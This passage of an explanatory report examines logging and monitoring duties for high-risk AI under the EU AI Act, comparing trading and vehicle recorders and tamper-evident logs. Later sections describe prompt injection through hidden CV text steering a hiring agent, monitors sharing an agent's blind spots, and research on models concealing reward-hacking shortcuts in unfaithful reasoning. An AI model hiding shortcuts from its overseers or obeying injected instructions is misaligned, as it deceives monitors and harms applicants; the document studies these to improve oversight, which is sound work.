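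The requirements could become weaker still for products under Annex I, because the Commission may limit Articles 12, 19 and 21, among others, where product laws offer equivalent protection. For machinery, the Commission must carry over the requirements of Articles 12 and 19 into machinery law.

### Post-market monitoring

Article 72 gives providers a reason to read the logs, because it requires them to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, to evaluate whether the systems still comply with the Act. Where relevant, they must also analyse how a system interacts with other AI systems. For instance, if the employer feeds the CV tool's ranking into another company's interview-scheduling software, the vendor may have to analyse how the two work together.

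Because of the word "actively", a vendor that only waits for complaints would not comply. Rejected applicants rarely know that a hiring tool ranked them, let alone that it ranked them wrongly, so a lack of complaints is very weak evidence that the tool works.

However, the vendor may not have the data. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, and Article 26(5) requires deployers to inform providers only "where relevant". An employer that runs the tool on its own servers could report a fault without handing over its logs. A sensible vendor would address this in the contract, for example by requiring customers to send it the distribution of scores each week. If the deployer is a police force, the vendor's monitoring duty does not cover the force's sensitive operational data, so the vendor may learn little about how its software performs in investigations.

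Every provider must base its monitoring on a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The 2024 text required the Commission to prescribe a template for this plan in a binding act by February 2026. The 2026 amendment replaced this with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027. According to its explanatory text, the template is voluntary and providers will be able to fit their monitoring to their own organisations. If the Commission meets the new deadline, providers of Annex III systems will have three months to use the guidance before their obligations begin. Banks and makers of regulated products that already have monitoring plans under other laws can add the AI elements to those plans if the result is equally protective.

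### Deadlines for reporting serious incidents

Article 73 comes closest to setting how quickly logs must be available, because a provider that must report a serious incident within days has to find out what happened in that time. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. That law includes rules against discrimination, so a hiring tool can cause a serious incident without physically hurting anyone.

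| Type of incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

These deadlines are outer limits, and they run from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The provider must report immediately once it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. If someone has died, a suspicion is enough. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. It must then investigate, and it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes before it has informed the authorities. A vendor that retrained a faulty CV tool before informing them could breach this rule, even if it only meant to fix the fault.

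The two-day limit for widespread infringements could easily apply to hiring software. These infringements include unlawful acts that harm the collective interests of people in at least two member states, not counting the states where the act took place and where the responsible company is established. If a German vendor's tool discriminates against older applicants in France, Spain and Poland, the vendor may have two days instead of fifteen. Taking a week to retrieve logs from each customer would then be too slow.

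The reporting deadlines depend on when a company becomes aware of a fault, so a company can delay them by not looking at its logs. A vendor that reviews its logs daily might have to report a fault in the first week, whereas one that reviews them quarterly might not have to report the same fault for three months. Article 72's duty of active monitoring limits this, because an authority could penalise the second vendor for inadequate monitoring even if its report was on time. But the authority would have to judge what monitoring was adequate, while a missed deadline is simple to prove.

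The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template for serious incidents in September 2025, almost two months after the deadline in the Act. The draft's examples of incidents include misclassifications and drops in accuracy, according to the law firm Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. These become serious incidents only if they lead to one of the harms in the definition. A provider would need logs of performance over time to notice either problem.

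#### Who reports to whom, and from when

A provider normally reports an incident to the market surveillance authority of the member state where it occurred. Under the 2026 amendment, providers that the AI Office supervises report to that office instead. This would include a company that built a hiring tool on its own general-purpose model. For medical devices, the AI Act's reporting duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights. So if software that reads brain scans misses a stroke and the patient dies, the manufacturer reports the death under medical device law.

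The amendment postponed the rules on classification, requirements and obligations, but not the chapter containing Articles 72 and 73. *Article 73*, an unofficial online copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, therefore gives a starting date of 2 August 2026, sixteen months before the logging duties begin for hiring tools. The earlier date probably has no effect yet, because the article applies to high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. A CV tool that is exempt because it was already on the market by then does not need to produce logs.

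### The two draft logging standards

Two draft standards could settle some of what Article 12 leaves open. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft European standard prEN 18229-1, went out for comment in May 2026. National standards bodies voted on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), the draft international standard ISO/IEC 24970, between November 2025 and February 2026.

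Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* how the international and European standards divide the work. Under the 1991 Vienna Agreement, the international and European standards organisations avoid developing the same standard twice. The international standard supplies the technical foundation. The European one refers to it, adapts it to the AI Act and includes an annex that maps its clauses to the Act's requirements. A provider that follows the European standard will therefore need the international one too. It will also need the standards on quality management and risk management, to which the European draft refers for some of its requirements.

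Judging by its contents list, prEN 18229-1 follows Article 12 closely. It defines an event, sets principles for logging and links them to levels of traceability. It then covers events that help to analyse hazardous situations, may indicate a substantial modification, or support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. A separate part covers the four minimum fields for remote biometric identification. According to *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, by the German technical association VDE, the draft also distinguishes changes inside a system, such as in its data or performance, from changes outside it, such as new users or a new environment.

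Under the draft, providers use risk management to identify which events their own system should log, and they have to keep reassessing that choice. The draft does not appear to contain a universal list of events. This is sensible for a standard that covers every sector, since a hiring tool and a surgical robot have few events in common. But a provider that overlooks a risk may fail to log the events that would have revealed it.

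On tampering, the draft has a heading for log protection, but that clause shares a single page with the clauses on storage, retention, life-cycle coverage and privacy, so it can hardly be detailed. None of the headings mentions real-time transmission. The international standard from ISO/IEC may go further on either point. According to its abstract, it covers common capabilities and requirements for logging and an "information model", a shared structure for the records that would help an authority compare logs from different vendors.

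Neither standard is finished. Smith reported that the international one had reached its final draft by June 2026, and a catalogue of standards still listed both as drafts in September. An older catalogue entry for the ISO/IEC text gave a publication date of 14 June 2027, less than six months before the duties begin for Annex III systems. Even after it is published, the European standard will create no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it.

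Official guidance might arrive earlier. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*), and guidance on the obligations is to follow. The Act calls for guidelines on Article 12 and on deployers' duties under Article 26, so the Commission could use them to say which events a hiring tool should log and how soon someone should read the logs.

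### What the vendor and the employer must keep

If the vendor releases its CV-screening tool in January 2028, after the obligations have begun, the logs each party must keep will depend mainly on where the tool runs.

| Record | Vendor | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Logs, if the tool runs on the vendor's servers | At least 6 months | At least 6 months for any logs it also controls |
| Logs, if the tool runs on the employer's servers | At least 6 months for any logs it also controls | At least 6 months |
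| Technical documentation, including the monitoring plan | 10 years | No duty |
| Quality management documents and declaration of conformity | 10 years | No duty |

The Act does not expressly require the vendor or the employer to keep the CVs, the individual scores, the reasons for a score, or the applicants' sex and ethnicity. The general purposes of Article 12(2) probably require some of this, since it would be hard for a vendor to monitor a scoring tool without recording scores, or for an employer to trace a fault to an update without the version number. The argument for keeping the CVs is weaker because they contain a lot of personal data. The logging rules also do not cover what happens outside the tool. If a recruiter reads the ranking, phones three applicants and hires one, the tool's logs need not record whom she called or why.

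Suppose an update on 1 March makes the tool misread two-column CVs, and applicants from one ethnic minority use this layout especially often, so that the fault amounts to unlawful discrimination. The tool logs every score, but the vendor reviews its logs only once a quarter and notices the problem on 1 June. The vendor must report it by 16 June, or by 3 June if the infringement is widespread. From 1 September, the vendor may start deleting the earliest logs of the fault unless an authority or another law prevents it.

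The vendor in this example could meet every fixed deadline in the Act, and an authority could still object that a quarterly review is too infrequent for a tool that scores 550 people a day. The authority would have to base that objection on Article 72, which requires monitoring "proportionate" to the technology and its risks but specifies no interval.

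## How would real-time logging work?

A vendor that wanted to catch the two-column fault on 1 March instead of at its quarterly review on 1 June would need real-time monitoring as well as automatic logging. The AI Act requires only logging, but EU law has required real-time monitoring of algorithmic trading since 2018.

### From event to alert

The vendor first has to decide which events trigger a record. For the CV tool, the obvious ones are the scoring of an application, a recruiter's review of the result and the final decision about the applicant. Failures need records too. If the tool logs only the CVs it scores, there will be no record of an applicant whose file it couldn't open. Changes to the tool, such as a new model version or a different cut-off score, also need records that identify who made the change and who approved it.

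When an event occurs, the tool gives the record a serial number, saves it locally and sends a copy within seconds to a separate store. The people who run the tool can add records to the store but can't edit or delete them. If the connection fails, the tool sends the saved records later. Serial numbers make missing records easy to spot. If record 48,213 arrives and record 48,212 never does, someone has to find out why. With 550 applications a day, several working hours without any records probably means that the logging has failed.

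A program checks every record against limits the vendor has set. People see only alerts and summaries, because nobody could usefully watch hundreds of scores every day. The vendor's engineers need the scores, errors and version numbers from all their customers, but not the applicants' names. The employer's recruitment manager needs to be able to look up a particular applicant. An outside certifier could also receive the alerts, which would make them harder for the vendor to ignore.

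A vendor might start with alerts such as these:

| Signal | Time to notice | First response |
|---|---|---|
| A record comes from an unapproved version | Seconds | The employer pauses the tool |
| No records arrive during working hours | A few hours | The vendor checks the connection |
| The share of scores below 5 out of 100 rises from 2% to 20% | About two hours | The vendor restores the previous version |
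| Recruiters overrule the tool far more often than usual | Days | The vendor examines the overruled cases |
| One group's selection rate falls from 20% to 15% | Two days or more | The employer pauses the tool and reviews the rejections |

The alert on very low scores would catch the two-column fault. The tool scores about 46 CVs in two hours, and one of them would normally score below 5. If the fault raised that count to nine, the difference would be obvious. The last alert takes much longer because the change it is meant to detect is smaller and harder to distinguish from chance.

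### A record for one applicant

Suppose an applicant sends her CV in February 2028. The tool gives her a low score, and a recruiter disagrees with it. The full record could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Written (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Application | A-20417, for job J-318 | 7 Feb, 09:14:07 |
| System version | Model 3.2, CV reader 1.8, settings 44 | 7 Feb, 09:14:07 |
| Input | References to the CV file and to the text the tool extracted from it | 7 Feb, 09:14:07 |
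| Output | Score of 41 out of 100 | 7 Feb, 09:14:07 |
| Threshold | 60 | 7 Feb, 09:14:07 |
| Human reviewer | Recruiter R-07 | 9 Feb, 11:32:40 |
| Override | Yes: "tool missed six years of relevant experience" | 9 Feb, 11:32:40 |
| Final decision | Invited to interview | 21 Feb, 15:05:12 |

The last three entries don't exist yet when the tool produces its score. The system writes a new entry for each later event under the same application number, because a recruiter who could go back and fill in the blanks could also change the score. Software joins the entries when someone looks up the applicant.

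The reference to the extracted text is easy to leave out, but it would be the most useful field for diagnosing the two-column fault, because the CV file would look normal while the extracted text would show lines from the two columns run together. The threshold matters because a score of 41 means little without it. An employer that raised its threshold from 40 to 60 would reject many more applicants without any change in their scores.

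The record doesn't contain the applicant's sex or ethnicity. To check for discrimination, the employer could ask applicants to volunteer this information, keep the answers in a separate file and link them to the log, by application number, only when it runs a test.

### How soon could a log reveal unfair outcomes?

A log can deliver each decision within a second, but a single decision rarely reveals discrimination. The monitor has to wait for enough decisions to tell a pattern of discrimination from chance.

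Suppose the employer knows from long experience that recruiters see 20% of the applicants from a certain group, because the tool scores them above the threshold. After an update, the rate falls to 15%. The usual statistical test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the employer wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The number of decisions it needs from the group is:

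n = (1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80) + 0.84 × √(0.15 × 0.85))² ÷ (0.20 − 0.15)² ≈ 470

The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% chance of a false alarm in a two-sided test, which looks for a rise as well as a fall, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. If 40% of the 200,000 yearly applicants belong to the group, about 219 of them apply each day, and the employer has enough data after just over two days. A smaller group or a smaller fall takes longer:

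| Group's share of applicants | Fall from 20% to 15% | Fall from 20% to 18% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 days | 14 days |
| 5% | 17 days | 112 days |

These times are optimistic because they assume that the employer already knows the normal rate exactly. If it instead compares the group with the other applicants over the same days, and those applicants still have a 20% rate, it needs about 760 decisions from the group, which takes three and a half days. The times are also based on treating all jobs alike, though selection rates differ greatly between accounting and warehouse jobs. A single vacancy with 400 applicants would have only 160 from the larger group, too few for the test.

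The delay is even longer if the employer wants to test final decisions instead of scores. The applicant in the example waited two weeks between her score and her invitation, so sending the records within a second instead of at midnight makes little difference, because it saves less than a day.

#### Why frequent checks raise false alarms

An employer might run the test every day and stop the tool at the first significant result. If the tool is fair, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. When each test uses only that day's applications, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Testing all the data collected so far lowers this chance because successive tests share most of their data, but ten evenly spaced tests still have about a 19% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

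The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the planned tests. With 30 tests at about 0.17% each, the overall chance of a false alarm stays below 5%. However, the employer then needs about 970 decisions from the group instead of 470, or nearly four and a half days of applications. Sequential tests, which are designed for repeated checking, usually cause less delay. An employer that monitors several age bands and ethnic groups has to account for those extra tests as well.

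Without such a correction, the alarms would soon lose their value, because a recruitment manager who has investigated four false alarms in a month will probably be slow to investigate the next one.

### Two speeds in the trading rules

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets out how investment firms must control their trading algorithms. Article 16 requires a firm to monitor all its algorithmic trading in real time while it is sending orders. The monitoring system must generate an alert within five seconds of the relevant event. According to the preamble to a companion regulation for trading venues, real-time alerts must come within that time to be effective.

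The five-second rule covers disorderly trading, such as an algorithm that suddenly floods the market with orders. For market manipulation, Article 13 gives firms until the start of the next trading day, or until the end of that day if people have to do part of the work. Manipulation usually emerges from a pattern of orders, since a single order may look innocent. Discrimination by a hiring tool is more like manipulation, while the two-column fault is more like a flood of orders. A sensible logging rule for hiring would therefore set a short deadline for technical faults and a longer one for unfair outcomes.

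The regulation also requires both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a separate risk control function to monitor it. The risk control function must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge the trader's decisions. Regulators and trading venues must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times, but the regulation does not require firms to stream their records to a regulator. Under a similar rule for the CV tool, someone outside the vendor's product team would receive the same alerts as the team.

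A firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, which the regulation calls "kill functionality". To cancel only some of them, it has to know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. Firms must also set limits that block unusually large orders before they reach the market. An employer could pause its CV tool just as quickly, but it could not take back the rejections it had already sent. If it held each rejection for a week before sending it, it could still cancel the most recent ones when an alarm went off.

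High-frequency trading firms must record every order immediately after submitting it and keep the record for five years, ten times the AI Act's minimum for logs. The record must include the time and a code for the person or algorithm that made the investment decision. Firms must also compare their logs with the records of trading venues, brokers and others, which can reveal missing entries. An employer could similarly compare the number of applications in its recruitment database with the number in its AI tool's log.

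The trading rules show that regulators can require real-time monitoring without third-party certification. Firms assess their own systems once a year, and their internal auditors check the report. The rules are weaker evidence that such monitoring would work for hiring. A trading firm can lose a lot of money through a faulty algorithm, so it has its own reasons to watch closely, while an employer may never notice that its tool wrongly rejects good applicants.

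### Recorders in automated vehicles

UN Regulation No. 157 requires a recorder in cars with automated lane keeping, which can steer, brake and accelerate by themselves on motorways and similar roads. According to the United Nations (2020), the regulation entered into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties.

The recorder does not store everything the car does. It writes an entry when one of a list of events occurs:

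- the system switches on or off
- the system asks the driver to take over
- the system overrides or weakens the driver's input
- an emergency manoeuvre starts or ends
- the car detects a collision
- the system or the vehicle fails severely

The full list also includes certain lane changes and the manoeuvre that brings the car to a stop if the driver doesn't respond. Each entry contains the type of event, any reason for it, the date, and the time to within one second. An investigator must also be able to tell which software version the car was running. The entries show whether the driver or the system was in control and whether the system had prompted the driver to take over. They don't include camera images, so they may not explain why the system failed to detect a lorry.

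The regulation also allows the driving system to switch on only if the recorder is working. If the recorder fails during a journey, the system must immediately ask the driver to take over. A similar rule would cause few problems for a hiring tool, because CVs can wait until logging works again. It would be harder to justify for software that looks for strokes in brain scans, since a delay could harm the patient more than a missing record would.

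When the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest ones. A footnote equates 2,500 entries with about six months of use, which is also the AI Act's minimum retention period. The data must survive a crash and remain readable if the car loses power, and the manufacturer must protect them against manipulation. Before the car goes on sale, the manufacturer must demonstrate all this to an outside technical service. Vehicle regulation thus combines an outside check with automatic logging. This is not real-time logging, because the car does not have to send its entries to anyone while driving, and they stay in the car until someone reads them out.

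UN News (2026) reported in June that newer UN rules for automated driving also require a recorder, along with an audited safety management system. Manufacturers must continuously monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road. This connects the recorder to routine supervision, whereas under Regulation 157 it is mainly for when something goes wrong.

### The ethical black box

The idea of a flight recorder for AI is older than the AI Act. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017) that robots and autonomous systems should continuously record sensor data and relevant internal states. They thought investigators would need these records to find out how and why a robot had caused an accident, and that the public was unlikely to trust robots without them.

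Four years later, both were among the 20 people who wrote a broader proposal, *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues). It recommended independent audits based on risk assessments before use, audit trails during operation and adherence to local rules. Analysts could use the audit trails to spot risks in real time or to reconstruct an accident afterwards. The proposal also called for developers to disclose anonymised data publicly. This goes further than aviation, where companies report individual incidents voluntarily and the public sees only some aggregate analysis.

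Falco and colleagues warned that a recorder alone would not make AI as safe as aviation. Air accident investigators also interview witnesses, examine wreckage and interpret all the evidence together. In 2021, social robots and similar systems had no standard for recorders and no established process for investigating accidents.

Winfield was already working on the first problem in 2021, when he wrote in Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* that he had started programming a black box in software. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues then published a draft open standard, version 0.1, in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) and asked for comments.

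The draft divides the records into three types. One record identifies the robot, its manufacturer, and a responsible person. Another gives the number of stored records and the dates of the oldest and newest. The rest contain operational data, such as motor positions, sensor readings, camera images, and the robot's decisions and the reasons for them. Data may flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect what the robot does. The same rule would suit a CV tool, because logging a score should never change it.

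The draft requires less than the name "ethical black box" suggests. It requires operational records to include the time and a checksum, but makes sensor readings, decisions and reasons optional, so a manufacturer could comply with a recorder that would be almost useless to an investigator. The checksum, a short number computed from the record, can reveal accidental damage but offers little protection against a dishonest operator, who can edit the record and compute a new checksum.

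For AI systems in general, the closest successors are the AI Act's logging rules and the two unfinished standards from ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC. Investigation procedures are less developed. After a serious incident, the Act makes the provider responsible for the first investigation, whereas in aviation an independent agency normally investigates.

### How to make tampering detectable

Tamper-evident logs usually rely on a cryptographic hash function, which turns a record of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32-byte fingerprints. Changing a score in a record from 41 to 71 produces a completely different fingerprint, and the function is designed so that nobody can feasibly find a second record with the same fingerprint.

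In a hash chain, each fingerprint depends on the record and on the fingerprint before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} || r_i)

Here r_i is the new record, h_{i−1} is the previous fingerprint, the two bars mean that the system joins them end to end, and H is the hash function. If the vendor later alters record 500, fingerprint 500 no longer matches. Fingerprint 501 was computed from the original fingerprint 500, so it and every later fingerprint no longer match either.

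However, a vendor that controls the whole log can alter record 500 and then recompute every later fingerprint. For a year of CV records, an ordinary laptop could do this in seconds. The vendor could also cut off the last thousand records and leave a shorter chain that still looks valid. To prevent this, the vendor has to send fingerprints to someone else, such as the employer, a certifier or a timestamping service. If the employer receives the latest fingerprint every hour, any change to older records will create a mismatch with the employer's copy, but the vendor can still alter records from the past hour. Real-time transmission sends each fingerprint within seconds, which leaves almost no time for changes.

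#### Merkle trees

Checking one record against a hash chain is cumbersome. Suppose a rejected applicant wants proof that the record the vendor showed her matches the one in the log. She would need every later record up to the next lodged fingerprint, and those records contain other people's data.

A Merkle tree avoids this by combining the fingerprints in pairs. With 100,000 records, the system computes 100,000 fingerprints, then joins and hashes each pair, which leaves 50,000. It repeats this to get 25,000, then 12,500, and so on, until only one fingerprint, called the root, remains after 17 rounds. The vendor deposits only the root with an outsider.

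To check her record, the applicant computes its fingerprint and asks the vendor for the one it was paired with. She hashes the two together, asks for the next partner, and continues up the tree. After at most 17 steps she should arrive at the lodged root. The proof therefore consists of 17 hashes, or 544 bytes at 32 bytes each, which is shorter than many emails. If the log doubled to 200,000 records, she would need only one more hash. The proof also doesn't contain anyone else's CV or score. (The vendor should add a random value to each record before hashing it, or someone could identify a short record by trying out likely contents.)

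The applicant also needs to know that the vendor hasn't shown the authorities a different root from the one it showed her. Several outsiders can prevent this by keeping copies of the root and comparing them.

#### Grades of evidence

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading evidence by the strongest kind of tampering it can withstand:

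| Grade | Evidence | Tampering it withstands |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI system's own account of what it did | None |
| 1 | Logs that the provider controls | By the AI system, but not by the provider |
| 2 | Merkle trees with roots held by outside witnesses | Changes after the provider has lodged the root |
| 3 | Records created in attested execution | Fabrication before the provider lodges the root |

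In attested execution, special hardware signs a statement identifying the program that produced a record. An outsider can then verify that a score came from version 3.2 of the CV tool and not from a script that made up plausible numbers. This grade of logging still depends on trustworthy hardware and trustworthy outside witnesses.

An ordinary vendor log reaches grade 1. For the CV tool, grade 2 seems a reasonable target, because it requires little more than sending 32 bytes to the employer at regular intervals. Grade 3 would probably be excessive. Ghanem and Al-Bander think a conventional audit is enough for a system that only scores applications and leaves the decision to a human. They developed the grades for AI agents, which act with much less supervision.

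### What changes for AI agents

An AI agent uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps. A hiring agent might read an applicant's email, open her CV, look up her former employers, send her a question and book an interview, rather than just score her CV. A record with only one input and one output would leave out most of these steps.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources on how to control what agents may do. They take the tool call as their basic unit, meaning each occasion on which the agent asks outside software to read, send, change or compute something. An agent can do harm in the world only through such calls, so they are also the natural events to log. Surapani and colleagues describe a call by seven elements, which for an interview invitation might be:

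| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Chain of authority | Recruiter R-07, the employer, the hiring agent, its scheduling sub-agent |
| Operation | Send a message |
| Target | The employer's email system |
| Arguments | The applicant's address and the text of the invitation |
| Permitted scope | Contact applicants for job J-318 |
| Context | Time and session number |
| Origin of the information | The recruiter's request and the applicant's CV |

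An agent's record lists the chain of authority in place of the single "human reviewer" in the CV tool's record. When one agent delegates work to another, the email system may receive only the last agent's credentials, so an investigator needs the rest of the chain to find out which person, if any, wanted the message sent. Each record should also include the number of the step that led to it, so the investigator can reconstruct the order of events.

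The origin of the information matters because of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material it reads. An applicant could write on her CV, in white text on a white page, that the agent should invite her and reject everyone else. If the agent obeys, a simple log shows only an authorised agent sending authorised emails. A log that also records the source of the agent's instructions would lead the investigator to the CV. The system should also log refused calls, since a series of them may be the first sign of an attack.

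With agents, an alert may also come too late to prevent harm. A CV tool's score does no harm until someone acts on it, but an agent can send 500 rejections before a recruiter opens the alert. A program should therefore check each irreversible call before it takes effect, much as trading firms check orders before they reach the market. The log then records both the request and the decision to allow or block it.

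Checking calls individually isn't always enough. An agent allowed to read any applicant's file could read 5,000 files in an hour and piece together information the employer never meant to give it, even though each call was within its permissions. Surapani and colleagues list limiting such combined effects and enforcing permissions while the agent is running among the main unsolved problems.

The number of records also grows. If each application takes 30 tool calls, 200,000 applications produce six million records a year, or more than 16,000 a day. A Merkle tree can handle this easily, since a proof for six million records needs only 23 hashes, but people would need other AI systems to help them read the log. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a monitor from the same model family as the agent tends to share its weaknesses, so a hidden instruction that misleads one may mislead the other. In their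 model, if the correlation between monitors' mistakes is 0.5, an unlimited number of monitors is worth no more than two independent ones.

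## What can logs prove, and what do they miss?

A complete log can usually show what an AI system did and which version did it. It rarely shows why, although it can give investigators the material to find out, and it cannot by itself establish whether a decision was lawful. Even a complete log helps only if someone examines the relevant entries.

### Four questions about one rejection

Suppose a woman applies for a job in February 2028 through the CV-screening tool. Her CV has a three-year gap, during which she looked after her children. The tool gives her 38 out of 100, below the threshold of 60. A recruiter confirms the result, and two weeks later the employer rejects her. The employer and the vendor have logged everything they could.

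| Question | What the log contains | What an investigator still needs |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The score, the threshold, the recruiter's confirmation and the rejection | Usually nothing |
| Which version did it? | Model 3.2, CV reader 1.8, settings 44 | A working copy of that version |
| Why did it happen? | Her CV, the extracted text and any reasons the tool wrote | New tests with altered CVs |
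| Was it lawful? | Her score and everyone else's | The applicants' sex, the employer's justification and a legal judgement |

The log is incomplete even as a record of what happened. It may show that the recruiter clicked "confirm" after eleven seconds, but not whether she spent that time reading the CV.

The version number in a log helps an investigator only if the vendor still has that version of the model. If engineers replaced model 3.2 in April and kept no copy, the investigator can't test it. The AI Act requires vendors to keep certain documents for ten years, but these don't expressly include a working copy of the model.

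To find out why the applicant scored 38, an engineer can rerun the same version of the tool on her CV with one change. The engineer should close the gap by moving her earlier jobs three years later, because filling it with another job would also give her three more years of experience. If the score rises to 63, the gap kept her below the threshold. A tool built on a language model may score the same CV differently each time. If it does, the engineer should compare average scores over, say, fifty runs of each CV. The engineer can't do any of this if the vendor logged only daily average scores.

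Knowing the cause of the rejection doesn't settle whether it was lawful. Under EU equality law, an employer may use a neutral criterion that puts women at a particular disadvantage only if the criterion serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The investigator would have to find out whether the tool's treatment of gaps disadvantages women more than men, and a court would then have to judge the employer's reasons for penalising gaps.

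### Why a model's written reasoning is weak evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A vendor could log this text and offer it as the reason for a score. For the rejected applicant, it might read "limited recent experience with the required software". But the model also generated that explanation, which may not describe what determined the score.

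Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers by adding hints about the answer to questions. When a model changed its answer to match a hint, the researchers knew what had caused the change and could check whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about one time in four, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026).

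Misleading reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) asked models separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models systematically answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate reached 13% for one production model, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering. The low rates are encouraging, but this method catches only models that contradict themselves. It would miss a hiring tool that consistently marked applicants down for career gaps and gave software experience as the reason.

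Training can make the problem worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning a high score in training without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the model didn't stop taking them. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in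 mentions.

This was a small run and not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But a vendor could easily make the same mistake with a hiring tool. If it penalised the tool for mentioning career gaps in its reasons, the tool might learn to leave them out but still mark applicants down for them, which would make the log look better without helping the applicants.

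Written reasoning is still worth logging. In OpenAI research described by Naru News, a monitor with access only to a model's actions caught 60% of one kind of cheating, compared with 95% when it also had the model's reasoning. If a hiring tool writes that an applicant "is probably over 55" and then ranks him low, the employer should investigate. The lack of any mention of age is much weaker evidence that the tool ignores it. There may also be less reasoning to log in future. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) cites a press report that OpenAI's Astra model can work outside the usual sequential thinking.

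### Can a lawful log still fail to prove oversight?

An employer may have to show that a person could have stopped its AI system, as well as what the system did. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a company can satisfy the duty to log and still have records that cannot support such a finding. The argument is about AI agents and covers only yes-or-no findings about particular events:

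1. A record can establish a finding only if the contents of the record settle whether the finding is true.
2. The truth of many findings about oversight depends on the legal category of an event and on how events relate to each other.
3. A bare log lists actions, their times and whether the system permitted them. It contains neither the legal categories nor the relations.
4. Article 12 of the AI Act requires automatic recording, but does not expressly require categories or relations.
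5. A company can therefore comply with Article 12 and be unable to show from its log that effective human oversight, which Article 14 requires, was possible.

A log that records only an AI system's actions can't show whether a person could have stopped them. Suppose a hiring agent scores an applicant at 09:14 and sends her a rejection at 17:00. At one employer, the recruiter has a working button to stop the rejection, while at another, the recruiter lost permission to use the button when she changed teams. Both employers' logs would contain the same entries. Making the logs tamper-evident wouldn't help, since that only shows whether anyone has altered the entries.

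Janssen works through four such findings:

| Finding | What a bare log lacks |
|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the organisation? | The category of the data and whether the channel was external |
| Could a human have intervened? | Who had the authority to do so, and how much time they had |
| Did an information barrier hold? | Whether the information sent came from the information read |
| Was an agent's authority valid? | When someone granted or revoked it, and what it covered |

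In Janssen's example of an information barrier, one agent is allowed to read confidential files about a company takeover and another is allowed to message the trading desk. The barrier is breached only if information from the files reaches the traders, which a list of permitted actions can't show.

#### How strong is the argument?

The first premise is close to true by definition, and the conclusion about bare logs follows easily from it. The premise about what logs contain is more open to dispute. Janssen concedes that the argument would be trivial if companies' logs already contained categories and relations, but there is some evidence that many don't. Surapani and colleagues hold that people should be able to trace each consequential action of an agent to a human, confine it to what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably allow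 all three.

The legal premise that a bare log satisfies Article 12 is also open to challenge. Article 12 requires logs to record events relevant to monitoring by the deployer, and an authority could decide that a log doesn't meet this requirement if it leaves out who was able to intervene. Janssen rates the claim about Article 12 as defensible but contestable, which seems fair.

The best reply is that courts don't read logs in isolation. A judge who wants to know whether the recruiter could have stopped the rejection can also check the employer's history of account permissions, read the manual and question the recruiter. The log then needs to record only the time and her account number. It doesn't need to record legal categories either. If the log keeps the text of a message, a lawyer can decide later whether it contained health data, and will probably do so more reliably than software that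 labelled the message when the agent sent it.

Janssen could partly accept this, because the criterion allows a record to contain the missing information in a "functionally equivalent form". But then the criterion applies to all the evidence together, and the log itself can be quite plain. That reduces the argument to useful advice about records that companies often neglect. Many systems overwrite the old list of permissions whenever someone changes it, so by the time of a trial the employer may no longer know who could have stopped a rejection in February 2028. Logging each change of permissions would easily solve this.

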